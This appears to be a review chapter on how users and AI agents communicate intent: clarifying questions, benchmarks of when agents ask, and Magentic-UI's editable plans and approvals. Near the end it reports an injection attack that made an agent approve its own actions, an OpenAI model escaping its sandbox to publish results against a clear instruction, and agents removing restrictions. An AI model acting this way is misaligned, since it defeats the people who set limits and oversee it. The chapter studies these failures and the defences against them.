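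*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what users and these agents need to tell each other. It lists twelve challenges. Three concern what the user must tell the agent: what to achieve, which preferences to respect and what to do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must tell the user, such as what it is about to do and whether its work had side effects. The other four apply in both directions and include how much detail to give and how the user can check that the agent has understood.

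They treat a user's limits on an agent, such as a ban on sharing personal data, as a kind of preference. Their list for the agent's side includes permission, meaning that the agent should explain what it intends and get approval before an action that is costly, hard to undo or possibly against the user's wishes. In one of their scenarios, an agent deletes old files to clear space on a server, including project documents that the user had meant to look through first. In another, an agent reports every small change to a user's social media schedule, so the user overlooks an important notice that a post will now coincide with a sensitive event.

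Earlier systems avoided some of these problems by limiting the requests they accepted. Automated planners took goals in a formal language, which was precise but hard for most people to write. Voice assistants matched a simple request, such as setting an alarm, to one of a fixed set of skills. A modern agent may have to turn a vague request into dozens of steps. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting.

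Some of Bansal and colleagues' list resembles the SAT model, since both include showing what the agent is doing and what it will do next. Bansal and colleagues build on research into "grounding", the process by which two people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. They don't discuss SAT, so the two lines of work seem to have reached similar lists separately. Grounding research puts more weight on evidence of understanding, because speakers usually try again when they get no sign that the other person has understood.

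Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) do draw directly on the older work. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, they use Endsley's three levels to sort what an agent should reveal into its current state, its reasoning and its projections, and they add choices about when and how to reveal it. Their scheme covers only messages from the agent to the person, as the original SAT model did.

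Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, connect language-model agents with research on adjustable autonomy, the study of when a machine should act alone and when it should hand a decision to a person. They point out that users usually describe the result they want much more explicitly than which decisions the agent may make on its own. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and may mention neither. The assistant also has to tell lasting preferences from temporary ones and notice when priorities change, the problem that led Chen and her colleagues to call their model dynamic.

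A request can fail at three points, and the traveller may be equally annoyed each time.

| Failure | Invented example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| To convey intent | She doesn't mention that she is bringing a bicycle | The agent asks about luggage |
| To interpret it | She writes "in time for a meeting at noon" and the agent books a train that arrives at 11.55 | The agent shows her the arrival time before booking |
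| To follow it | She writes "ask me before you pay" and the agent pays | The software blocks payment until she approves |

Bansal and colleagues make part of this distinction when they warn that stating a goal isn't enough if the agent misunderstands or ignores it.

### Taking the details out of a bug report

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when a request lacks information they need. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports, or "issues", from twelve software projects. For each issue, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. People had already checked that each issue contained enough information for a programmer to fix it.

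The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a short summary that described the general problem without the details needed to solve it. The summaries kept about 18 per cent of the original words on average. The model mainly removed error messages and code samples. For example, one summary stated that a method failed with a certain type of data but did not name the method.

Each agent then worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played this user, the person who had reported the problem. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files that needed changing. It answered only from this material, and if the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information. For example, an agent that asked which method was failing got the name. Agents were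 told that the summary left out useful details and that they could consult the user at most three times.

All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked questions than when they had only the summary. The largest relative improvement was 74 per cent, which would take a model from solving 20 per cent of issues to about 35 per cent. But every model still did significantly worse than with the full issue, even though the simulated user also knew which files to change.

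When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 per cent of theirs, DeepSeek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent. The paper's breakdown of results implies that, with questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 62 per cent of issues, Qwen 3 Coder 55 per cent and Llama about 5 per cent. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, the two newest models, need checking because the paper's discussion of question quality gives 41.8 and 46 per cent instead.

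Letting the agents ask questions didn't reduce the number of steps they took. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, and Qwen took about 65 either way. When it had only summaries to work from, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code so widely and tried so many fixes that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 issues to limit the cost.

### Noticing that something is missing

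The researchers had told those agents that their information was incomplete. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full issue or a summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. A neutral instruction invited questions if anything was unclear, while a stronger one told agents that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a summary and how often they asked unnecessarily about a full issue.

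| Model | Failed to ask (neutral) | Asked needlessly (neutral) | Failed to ask (strong) | Asked needlessly (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers encouraged it more strongly to ask questions. Llama asked almost every time, whatever it had received. DeepSeek asked less when told that asking was vital, which is hard to explain. Qwen never asked on its own, so in the first experiment the researchers had to add a compulsory question stage.

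These results suggest that the benefit in practice would be smaller than the 74 per cent improvement. With the neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about only 19 per cent of the summaries. If questions help equally in all cases, it would get about a fifth of the benefit it got when it had to ask. The test was also easy, because the summaries were short and vague and an agent could have done well just by noticing that. A real request can run to several pages and still omit an essential detail.

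The models also differed in the questions they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that a user was unlikely to know, and Llama asked general questions, such as whether a workaround existed. Qwen asked the most questions, about six per issue compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4.

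Qwen sometimes asked the user where the faulty file was, got a correct answer and then searched the code for the file anyway. It solved 52 per cent of issues when it had been told a location and 55 per cent otherwise. The first group had only about 93 issues, so the difference could easily be chance.

The simulated user was patient, knew the answers and never changed its mind. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that real users may be less cooperative. Some of what the simulated user supplied was intent, such as how the program ought to behave, but much of it was evidence, such as an error message. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so the experiment gives little evidence about preferences or permission.

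### What newer models ask about

Later models still ask fewer clarifying questions than their users' omissions justify. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for invented users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. These rates aren't comparable with those for bug reports, because the tasks and instructions differ.

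The agents also tended to ask about the wrong things. Of 609 questions, 24 per cent concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement. When agents asked about a missing requirement in an information task, they went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases, whereas they met the same requirements 61 per cent of the time when they worked from the original request.

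In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. An agent that checked the site before asking, as Claude Sonnet tends to do, could have asked whether 2024 would do.

Agents responded much better to instructions about permission. On tasks that required an action, they checked with the user in 78 per cent of runs where the user had asked to review it first, and in 16 per cent where the user had told them to go ahead. So users who want to approve an action can usually get the chance by asking for it, though 78 per cent is too low for a payment or a deletion.

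How much a clarifying question helps also depends on what kind of information is missing from the request. *AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints. It estimates the benefit of clarification from runs with complete instructions, not from runs in which agents receive real answers. Clarification raised the estimated success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by much less when the constraints were. Agents did far worse when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, and clarification reduced that difference by only 0.1 points, to 33.6.

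A likely reason is that an agent can finish the task without knowing about an unstated limit. It can't book a train ticket without knowing the traveller's destination, so it has to ask, but it can book a £140 ticket and report success without knowing about her £80 limit. If that is right, people should put most effort into stating limits, because agents are least likely to ask about them.

Sometimes instructions contradict each other. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorts the obstacles in its programming and database tasks into missing information (42 per cent), ambiguous requests (36 per cent) and contradictions (22 per cent). In one task, the program must update the screen when the default country changes, but it must also ignore such changes once the page has loaded. An agent that reads only one of these requirements has no reason to ask which to follow.

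Training can make agents ask more often. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions in one test set. It judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases, including clear instructions. *CLEAT* also found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ considerably in how well they judged when to ask, much as Llama caught nearly every gap by questioning nearly everything. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measured which types of missing information affect success on programming tasks, then trained agents to ask about those.

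An agent can also state an assumption and proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a report, counts this separately from asking and from not noticing the gap. Stating a wrong assumption lets the reader see the misunderstanding, but if the assumption appears only in the finished report, the agent has already spent its time on the wrong question.

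Some agents handle missing information less openly. When *LHAW* (2026) removed needed information from long tasks, agents sometimes cut corners or removed restrictions. The paper recommends that agents ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, and CommPlan makes the same calculation for its robot. To make it, a language-model agent would need an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and the detection results suggest that many agents lack one.

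### Editing the plan together

The agent can also show the user its whole plan and let her change it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic-UI*, which does this for web browsing, programming and work with files. They present it as a response to the challenges in Bansal and colleagues' paper. The user can intervene at any time, much as a supervisor can with the privileged loop of the Dynamic SAT model, though the similarity seems coincidental.

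A lead agent called the Orchestrator first asks the user a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain English and assigns each step to another agent, such as one that controls a browser. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes by message or request a new plan. The agents start work only when the user accepts the plan.

The Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. It needs the user's approval again to change the plan. She can pause the work, add an instruction or take over the browser herself, for instance to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. The Orchestrator can also ask her for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first.

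A separate mechanism determines when the agent needs the user's permission. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always needs approval to upload a file and never needs it to scroll a page. Clicking a button could do anything from opening a menu to placing an order, so another language model judges whether to ask the user first.

This only works if the software keeps the agent away from its own controls. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the normal system and none succeeded. When they switched the protections off, they could use text on a web page to make the agent log into its own interface and approve its own actions.

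### Simulated users and real ones

To measure how much human help improved the system's success, Mozannar and colleagues had language models play the user. The tasks were 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% |
| User played by a more capable model | 42.6% |
| User played by the same model, with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% |

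The simulated user with notes raised the success rate by 21.6 points, although the system asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues see this as a sign that even light human involvement can help a great deal. But the simulated user also gave the final answer whenever the system failed to produce one, which happened in 18 per cent of tasks, and the notes often contained the correct answer. So up to 18 of the 21.6 points could have come from the user's answers rather than from better work by the agents.

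The tasks also have little to do with intent, because the system did not need to learn anyone's preferences. A GAIA question has one correct answer, such as the last digit of a code number that the agent has to look up and calculate, and the simulated user helped by knowing how to find it.

Twelve real users spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven of them edited plans before the work began, mostly to add personal preferences. Some found it easy to write down what they wanted when they had a draft to correct. Showing people a plan may therefore draw out intentions they wouldn't have thought to put in the request, much as IMPACT's displays could show operators what they were giving up.

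Four participants found that the system followed plans faithfully, but the ten who tried to make changes while it was working had mixed success. One complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Another told it to use weekend prices, but it used Monday's.

One explanation for this is that the Orchestrator passes each step to another agent, which may take many actions to complete it and change its approach without reporting back. Mozannar and colleagues found that agents often did more than a step's description called for. A user who accepts the step "find the ticket prices" hasn't approved every site the agent will visit to carry it out.

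Several participants wanted changes to when the system asked for their input and how they could respond. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. Six saw no need to approve adding something to a shopping basket, while four wanted to approve payments. Three were annoyed at having to approve plan changes they had requested themselves. Four wanted an option other than approving or rejecting an action. A rejection alone doesn't tell the agent what to do instead, which is also why the scouts needed so many answers to learn their commander's values.

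People didn't always correct the agent when they could. One participant saw that it was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial site, said that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether editing the plan improved the results. The twelve participants gave Magentic-UI an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five agreed that they would like to use it often. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they would need long controlled trials to find out whether it makes people more productive. Its memory also stores plans but not preferences, so a user who saves a shuttle booking can repeat it but can't teach the system that she always prefers a window seat.

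### A clear instruction that a model broke

Questions and editable plans help when the user hasn't conveyed their intent or the agent has misinterpreted it, but they can't help much if the agent has the right instruction and acts against it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case with an internal model built to work alone for long periods.

OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules tell entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model found a significant improvement and submitted it on GitHub. It was working in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have prevented this, but it spent about an hour finding a way out. Earlier models had given up at that point.

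OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Asking for approval would have mattered here because nobody could take the information back.

The case is best seen as a failure to follow a clear limit, because OpenAI had conveyed its intent. "Only to Slack" rules out GitHub without naming it, and no clarifying question could have made it much plainer. The sandbox was a further sign that the model wasn't supposed to publish anything. The model may have misinterpreted the request by taking the contest's rules as part of the task, in which case it faced a contradiction of the kind that *HiL-Bench* describes. Even so, it shouldn't have given the rules as much weight as the instruction, because the instruction came from the person in charge and the rules came from a document it read while working.

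The cause of that failure is less certain. The model may have lost track of the instruction or given the contest's rules priority, and OpenAI doesn't say which. It does report that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. If the model forgot, reminding it of the limit before each major step could help. If it put the contest's rules first, developers would need to train it to rank a user's instruction above anything it reads during the task. The attacks on Magentic-UI exploited the same weakness by putting instructions on a web page.

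OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Magentic-UI's approval system judges each action separately. OpenAI warns that judging actions separately can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something the user would never have approved.

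When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it could on a machine because some were stuck. OpenAI has reported no serious breach since it restored limited access, but it gives no detection rates, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results.

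The incident also shows a limit of telling users what an agent believes about them. Before the incident, the model could have displayed "post results only to Slack", and its supervisor would have seen that it had understood her correctly. Asking an agent to repeat its instructions tests whether it has understood them, not whether it will follow them, so someone still has to check what it did, or the software has to make the forbidden action impossible.
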